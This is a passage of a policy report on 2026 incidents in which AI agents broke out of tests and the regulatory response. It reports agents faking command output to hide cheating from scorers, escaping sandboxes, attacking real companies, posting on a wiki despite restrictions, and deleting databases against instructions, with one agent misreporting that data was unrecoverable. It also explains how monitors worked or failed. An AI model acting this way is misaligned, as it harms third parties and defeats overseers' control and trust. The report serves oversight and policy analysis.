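OpenAI has since introduced a stricter procedure. A monitor reads each model's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

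Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. If this rule had applied on 19 July, and the alert had counted as severe, the pause would have been due soon after 13:00, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. The effect on 27 June is less clear, because that alert came from ordinary security software and concerned suspicious activity inside the network, which might not have qualified as severe. OpenAI is still writing the list of behaviours that trigger each level of response.

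The procedure also leaves some of the delay out of its targets. The total time is

monitor's own delay + up to 30 minutes to notify + up to 30 minutes to decide + time to shut down

and only the middle two have limits. OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page, and to stop every run of a given kind at once. An hour is fast enough for an intrusion that takes 13 hours. The cost of a false alarm is also low in a test, because a pause wastes computing time but doesn't hold up anyone's order or payment. A deployer whose agent serves customers all day would find the same rule more expensive.

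### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face recognised the intrusion a week before OpenAI did, even though it had no access to the agents' reasoning or instructions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an automated system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine alerts.

That system was still too slow to prevent the damage. Several security tools produced signals during the intrusion, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. The worst of the intrusion happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert in this case did not. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, about two and a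 half days after the agents first extracted confidential data.

Hugging Face then tried to use commercial AI models to help it read more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to an open model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Speed mattered because a victim can't cancel stolen passwords until it knows which ones the intruder has. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

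Hugging Face reversed part of the harm. It replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. But nobody can undo the agents' copying of private code and the solutions to some of the tests.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators were unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period to study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI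 could remove any non-public information from the published account, though the investigators wrote that they had marked every redaction important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned changes. The late May sighting and the 19 July attack fell outside the period. The 27 June decision fell within it, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's own account of when its staff noticed each signal and what they did next. Hugging Face's account independently supports the dates of the breach, but not the dates of OpenAI's earlier warnings.

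Within those limits, the inquiry found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, to hide their cheating from the program that scored the test. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained outputs faked in this way. The fakes were small, obvious experiments, and setting them up left visible traces.

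OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the monitors use a different record. Either way, digital signatures like those Rhodes and Kang propose would not have exposed the fakes if the false output had entered the log before signing. To catch such fakes, the recorder has to run where the agent can't reach it and capture what the tool actually does.

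The inquiry also shows how hard it is to review agents' logs after a large incident. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credit. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators caught the agents making errors and could not rule out that the agents had also been misleading.

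### Anthropic: incidents found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. It later found a fourth incident.

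In all four incidents, Claude's exercise was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but an error in the setup, built by an outside firm, left the connection open.

| Model | When | What it did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Not published |
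| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs | It carried on after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | The software registry removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | Between April and July | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It realised the target was real and stopped |

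Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an hourly monitor would have had many chances to intervene. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact, though it had monitored some high-risk tests live. Two of the first three victims had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

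The fastest detection came from PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package. PyPI's automatic security system removed the package within about an hour, without any information about the agent. The removal protected anyone who might have installed the package later, but a security company's scanner had already run it, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get into the company's systems.

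The internal model's decision to stop offers only limited reassurance, because the model continued the attack in most of the reruns that Anthropic later started from different points in the same transcript.

Anthropic's first review missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The review covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Staff found the omitted transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for a planned review that METR had not yet started.

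The next search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, so only about one flag in 1.3 million pointed to one of them. No security team could work with live alerts that so rarely involved a real incident, but that rate is tolerable in a search of old records, where a second AI model can spend weeks reading everything. Because the search took place afterward, it could not stop any of the seven runs.

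Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. On 30 July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the model's behaviour, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. After further work it concluded that Claude had tended to disregard strong evidence that the systems were real. It blamed the mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. An early report is still worthwhile even if part of it turns out to be wrong, because victims need to know within hours or days that someone has been in their systems, and the cause can take months to establish.

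### Replaying the incidents with better monitors

Both companies later checked whether their newer monitors would have caught the agents.

| Monitor | Result when applied to the incidents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor | Would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's "auto-review", which checks risky actions for customers | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
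| Anthropic's new live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters | Would have blocked the three incidents first disclosed |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have blocked two of those three |
| Anthropic's new offline monitor, which reads the chain of thought | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Auto mode ignores the agent's explanations, so it doesn't have this weakness, but it also missed one of the three incidents. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning, which probably helped in the replay because OpenAI's agents reasoned openly about trying to deceive the scoring program. Such a monitor would find much less evidence if a model's reasoning had wrongly concluded that its actions were harmless.

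All these results benefit from hindsight, because the companies knew what the agents had done when they built or chose the monitors. It would be surprising if most of the monitors had failed. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless runs its monitor would also have flagged that week. A monitor that paged the security team fifty times a day would also have paged them before the breach, but staff might well have dismissed that page.

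A replay also can't show how people would have responded. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test run. Anthropic reports that automated monitors flagged some of its training exercises as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms. The live classifier that Anthropic described on 31 August blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person, so it doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision at short notice. The replay of Anthropic's live monitors is therefore more encouraging than OpenAI's, although Anthropic's summary doesn't give an error rate either.

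Tests that the monitors' designers can't see in advance would provide better evidence. OpenAI plans to probe its own controls regularly with automated tools. If it published how many probes its staff caught and how long they took to stop each one, outsiders could judge the 30-minute rule by its results.

### A government portal and a German wiki

Two other OpenAI incidents took even longer to reach the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first from documents released in the Australian parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

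OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

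Most of the 97 days between the breach and its disclosure passed before the government had any chance to act. Detection took about 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to tell the victim, which left 14 for the government. Better monitoring would have shortened only the time to detection. There is no sign that anyone stopped the agent, which probably finished its task.

In the second incident, in May, OpenAI agents on timed web-research tasks began writing publicly visible messages to each other on DSEWiki, a small German programming wiki. Their environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, but the agents created backup pages and continued.

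The moderators had noticed the vandalism but couldn't switch off the agents, and they may not have known whose they were. Satter reports for Reuters that OpenAI learned of the incident weeks before it became public in early September but kept quiet while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since said that it needs to disclose more and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

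### Deleted databases in customer use

Customers' agents work under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software its programming agent normally runs with could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the rate in its test setup. In the best-known incidents from customer use, an agent with legitimate access destroyed something that belonged to its own user, rather than breaking into a system.

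In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, made by Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, had hit a problem in a test environment and used an access key it found in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, kept PocketOS's backups in the same place as the data, so a single command removed both. Crane publicized the incident shortly afterwards, and Railway recovered the data within days.

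In July 2025 an agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin found out while he was still working with the agent, and published his account within days. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

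No alert could have saved either database, because each deletion was over before anyone could have read one. A blocking check could have saved them, for example by requiring a person's confirmation before deleting a live database. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but no software enforced that instruction. Both companies were lucky that the time to irreversible harm was longer than they first thought. A deployer can find out whether its data is recoverable by restoring a backup before it needs one.

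A person can also notice an agent going wrong and let it continue. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, asked an agent to connect to his desktop computer. It connected and then, without being asked, began upgrading the system. Shlegeris noticed partway through and, by his own account, was amused enough to let it continue. The computer would then no longer start. He lost very little, but OpenAI's on-call staff made much the same choice on 27 June.

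### Detection times, and the cases nobody hears about

| Incident | Setting | Who noticed first | How long after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's software server | Test | OpenAI's security software | About a day to the alert, nine days until staff understood it |
| Breach of Hugging Face | Test | Hugging Face | At most two and a half days (OpenAI: nine days) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 intrusion | Test | Anthropic | About seven months |
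| Claude Opus 4.7 and internal model intrusions | Test | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | Test | PyPI's security system | About an hour (Anthropic: up to about three months) |
| Medicare portal | Internal research task | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| German wiki | Web-research tasks | The wiki's moderators | Not published |
| PocketOS database | Customer use | The customer | Soon after, but the deletion took nine seconds |
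| Replit database | Customer use | The customer | During the same project |

According to the table, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own live monitoring caught none of their agents' intrusions into other organisations while they were happening. But an automated alert on 19 July started the investigation that led OpenAI to Hugging Face, and automated systems at Hugging Face and PyPI detected intrusions before either developer did. The Next Web therefore goes too far when it argues that the two companies found the breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and never through automated detection.

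The times in the table can't give a reliable average. An incident that nobody has noticed yet has no detection time, so the slowest cases are missing. The fastest are mostly missing too, because companies rarely publish reports of actions their software blocked.

Incident reports probably overrepresent tests, because developers keep the transcripts and can search them later. Anthropic found a January intrusion in August only because it still had the records. If a customer's agent had done the same thing, the host's logs might have expired by then. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's public disclosure, so a developer that has reported no incidents may not have searched for any.

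The harms in the table are also unusually easy to recognise. A missing database is obvious to its owner, and a stolen password can leave traces in a log. None of the cases involves biased hiring or a wrongly refused insurance claim, which are much harder to notice.

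## What the law requires and what enforcement has followed

Most of the 2026 incidents became public because a company, a victim or a government chose to disclose them. The EU and three US states require some reports by law, and the EU's AI Act also requires firms to log and monitor certain systems. But the duties most relevant to firms that deploy agents don't apply yet, and by early December 2026 those already in force had not led to a fine over any of these incidents.

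### Duties, deadlines and maximum penalties

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The three American laws cover developers of the most advanced models.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act; Illinois: SB 315 |
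|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logs and records | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Technical documents and records of serious incidents | Published safety framework | Published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
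| Outside audit | No yearly audit, but some systems need an outside assessment before sale | The EU's AI Office can evaluate the model | No yearly audit | Illinois only: every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | New York: $1 million for a first violation |

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for high-risk systems, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the deadlines in the American laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives New York's penalty, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois audits.

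The EU maximum is normally the higher of the two amounts, but for small and medium-sized firms with high-risk systems it is the lower one, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows. Suppose a firm with a turnover of €10 million saves €200,000 a year by not monitoring its hiring agent. A regulator could fine it at most €300,000, so by Becker's condition the firm would have to expect a fine in at least two years out of three before monitoring paid off, and few regulators inspect that often.

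The American ceilings are low for the companies they cover. If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine deters it only from violations that save less than $100,000, which would not pay for one security engineer in California. A 3% fine on a company the size of Alphabet, by contrast, would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

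In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The duties to keep logs and monitor systems in use now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the delay covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73, which require developers to collect data on their systems after sale and to report serious incidents, are in a different chapter. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so the two articles probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

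### Which agents the rules reach

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out a deployer's main duties. A firm whose agent screens job applicants will have to monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and give them the authority to act. If the firm has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system. This disclosure helps with harms that only the victim can notice, since people rarely challenge an automated decision if they don't know software was involved.

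The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying suppliers or ordinary programming, so these rules wouldn't cover the wholesaler's invoice agent or the agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and Jason Lemkin. The three American laws don't apply to firms that only deploy agents. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small deployer's legal risk comes mainly from contracts, negligence claims and the rules of its own industry.

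The most detailed monitoring duties will apply to slow harms such as biased hiring, where logs and audits are useful. That is a reasonable place to begin, but it leaves a gap for fast, irreversible actions by ordinary business agents. No AI-specific law in the table requires a check that can block an action before it happens, even for an agent that can empty a company's bank account.

### How long logs last and when deadlines start

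According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life to help identify risks and support monitoring. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Logs for those systems must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A hiring agent's log may satisfy the article with far less detail than Rhodes and Kang propose.

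Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and developers have the same duty under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months can be too short. Anthropic found a January intrusion in August, when a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the January records. Both deployers and developers must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but the company itself is the first to judge whether it does.

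The reporting deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident. OpenAI took about 54 days to find its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, and none of those days would have counted towards a 15-day or 72-hour limit. A company that never searches its records may never have to report. The deadlines can shorten the delay before victims find out, but they don't require companies to detect incidents sooner.

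Article 73 is more useful once someone has noticed a problem. It lets a company send an incomplete report and complete it later, which suits cases like Anthropic's, where the first explanation turned out to be wrong. The company must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hide the cause. Presumably it can still switch an agent off, since doing so need not destroy evidence.

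### Below the threshold in California, reported in Brussels

The breach of Hugging Face was the first major test of the reporting rules. California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI.

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. If a developer loses control of a model, the event counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that faked the output of their commands, as OpenAI's did, would therefore not necessarily qualify. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, and their 72-hour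 reporting deadline will apply only to incidents that meet it. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly done so.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the company had to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

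Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. Foo (2026) quotes Commission officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the incidents before the public knew. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, said of the Hugging Face breach that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Both accounts can be true if the Commission didn't tell Parliament.

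Companies that decide when to report can wait a long time. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### What the AI Office has asked for and decided

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office gains power to demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |
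| 24 August | It sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says it can restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" |
| October | News outlets report requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in connection with the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January |

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the August requests went to more than 30 companies. Developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their additional duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the September warning, which named the strongest measure the Act allows but did not announce that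 the Commission would use it.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

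In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, the Commission had therefore not opened formal proceedings against either company or fined them over the incidents, though some news coverage calls the requests an investigation.

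The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exemption rules out a fine for the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems more likely to cover OpenAI's unreleased model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A narrow reading of the exemption also makes practical sense, because the intrusion was the same for Hugging Face whether the agents were part of a test or a product.

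The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and then require the company to change or withdraw it. Christoph notes that the Commission can also accept a company's promises and make them legally binding. An agent developer could, for example, promise to stop a test within a set time after a serious alert, which would do more to prevent another intrusion than a fine after the fact.

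*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as worded on ai-act-law.eu, puts missing or misleading answers to a request under the same ceiling as other breaches, 3% of turnover. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for failing to answer. A shared 3% ceiling reduces the temptation to hide a violation, because a company can't count on a smaller fine for withholding the evidence.

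Even if proceedings open soon, a penalty could take years. The closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025. If an AI case took as long, the logs would have to be kept for two years, four times the AI Act's six-month minimum.

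### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. A person who tells an agent to break into a competitor's network has that intent. But OpenAI's staff had told their agents to solve test tasks in a closed environment, and the agents found Hugging Face on their own. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to break into Hugging Face.

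The company that ran the agents is known, and carelessness can be enough for a negligence claim. It can also be enough for an EU fine, since Article 101 covers breaches that a developer commits "intentionally or negligently". So outside criminal law, Fischer and Presta are too pessimistic in concluding that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a suspicious run continue would matter much more in a case about carelessness than in a criminal trial. A prosecutor would have a better argument if a company kept running agents after learning that they regularly broke into other people's systems.

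### Lawsuits in the states and anger in Australia

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

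These suits concern conversations rather than agents that act through tools, and their allegations are still unproven. They matter because a claim that a company misdescribed its product doesn't depend on how an AI law defines an incident. A state might bring a similar case if a developer advertised an agent as closely monitored when nobody read the alerts. The harm would usually have happened already, though a court could order changes to the product for later users.

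Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". His government has since been preparing tougher AI rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A rule like Article 73, which calls for a quick report even if it is incomplete, would address that delay.

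### Washington's reporting process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. But in October 2026, the White House began building a reporting process after Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions. In one, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

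The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to the government. The next day, Hoefer writes, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents.

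The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications and the breach of Hugging Face both appear to fit. OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident when they first went online without permission in May, well over a month before they harmed another company.

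This definition is much better suited to early warning than California's, which usually requires someone to be hurt first. But it leaves out cases caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. If the wholesaler's agent paid a criminal because of hidden text in an invoice, that would be a security incident instead. The practices also cover only training and testing, so they don't apply to an agent working in a customer's accounts department.

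Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. OpenAI's hasty restart on 7 July shows why stronger controls should come first. However, companies can ignore the practices. The task force said developers "must" report, but its statement does not create a fine, and a future administration could drop the whole process.

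### What GovAI would change

GovAI argues that mandatory reports should cover near misses, and that the rules should apply not only to products on sale but also to training, testing and internal use, where nearly all the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and lists helping insurers estimate risk as one use for incident reports. Near-miss reports could give insurers some of the data they lack.

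The length of the reporting deadline would have mattered in the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI team saw an agent going online without permission in late May, and a report within 15 days would have reached a regulator about a month before the breach. On 27 June, staff traced another warning to the same set of tests. Under a 15-day limit, that report could have arrived as late as 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face, while a 72-hour limit would have required it by 30 June. In either case, the staff who decided that the run did not need to stop would also have had to recognise it as a near miss worth reporting.

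GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve, and to require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. The outside inquiry at OpenAI shows why both would help. Its terms left out how staff had responded to the warnings, but an investigator with legal powers could have asked why the run continued on 27 June. Preserved records would also let a second team check the answer. An investigation that begins after the logs have expired has to rely on what people remember.

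Another proposal is better attribution, which would have saved Hugging Face several days of not knowing whose agents had attacked it. GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes, regulators to check that the fixes are made, and the whole industry to learn from each case. There is already some evidence that sharing information works, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

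The most difficult proposal is a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer raises the concern that candid incident reports help plaintiffs and prosecutors, and Reed and colleagues raise the same concern about monitoring records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also discusses penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

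A safe harbour that cancelled all liability would leave victims to bear their own losses and weaken the incentive to prevent harm. US aviation law more narrowly keeps National Transportation Safety Board accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue on other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents, along with lower fines for prompt reports, would reduce the penalty for honest reporting while keeping the duty to pay for the damage.

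### Too many reports and too few people

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to The Next Web. It had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The July amendments add to the workload by giving the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems whose developer also makes the underlying model. These would include many of the best-known agents.

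Reports of near misses could easily overwhelm a team of that size. If 30 developers each reported one near miss a day, the unit would receive about 11,000 reports a year, or roughly 300 per staff member. Developers might also report trivial events to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find, the same problem that false alarms cause.

A sensible threshold would reduce the problem. The federal practices define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so a payment blocked for going slightly over a spending cap would not count. Developers could send monthly totals for routine blocks and full reports only when an agent got past a safeguard or nearly did. The regulator would still have to check some of the totals, since a company could classify an embarrassing event as routine.

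Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. A company with billions in revenue can afford the $400,000 of computing credit that the OpenAI inquiry used, but the same bill would ruin a three-person firm. Requiring independent investigations only for serious cases at large developers would avoid most of this burden, although small firms' agents can also do serious damage.

The Illinois audits may ease the staff shortage, because outside auditors will do work that a regulator could not. The auditors could test whether alerts reach someone with the authority to stop an agent, and how long that takes. However, the first audits are not due until 2028, and their value will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in the Gujarat experiment.

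### Whether the EU relies too much on documents

Critics of the AI Act say that it produces too much paperwork and too little current information about what AI systems are doing. Gardhouse and colleagues make a version of this argument about agents. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups add that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example about computing power and test results.

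The criticism is only partly fair to the rules for high-risk systems. They require systems to keep logs automatically, developers to keep collecting data and deployers to monitor the systems. But companies keep most of that information to themselves until something goes wrong or an authority asks for it, and the main duties have not taken effect.

The argument is more persuasive for general-purpose models. An honest safety document filed when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July could have described the repairs the company had just made, yet agents still escaped that night. Such a document can show whether a company has a procedure for stopping its agents, but not whether the procedure will work.

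The AI Office could use its power to request information to obtain the complete records of a few test runs, chosen at random after they finish, and compare them with what the company declared. Sending all the logs to Brussels would not solve the problem, because 36 people could not read them. The office could also ask for the time between each serious alert and the moment the run stopped.
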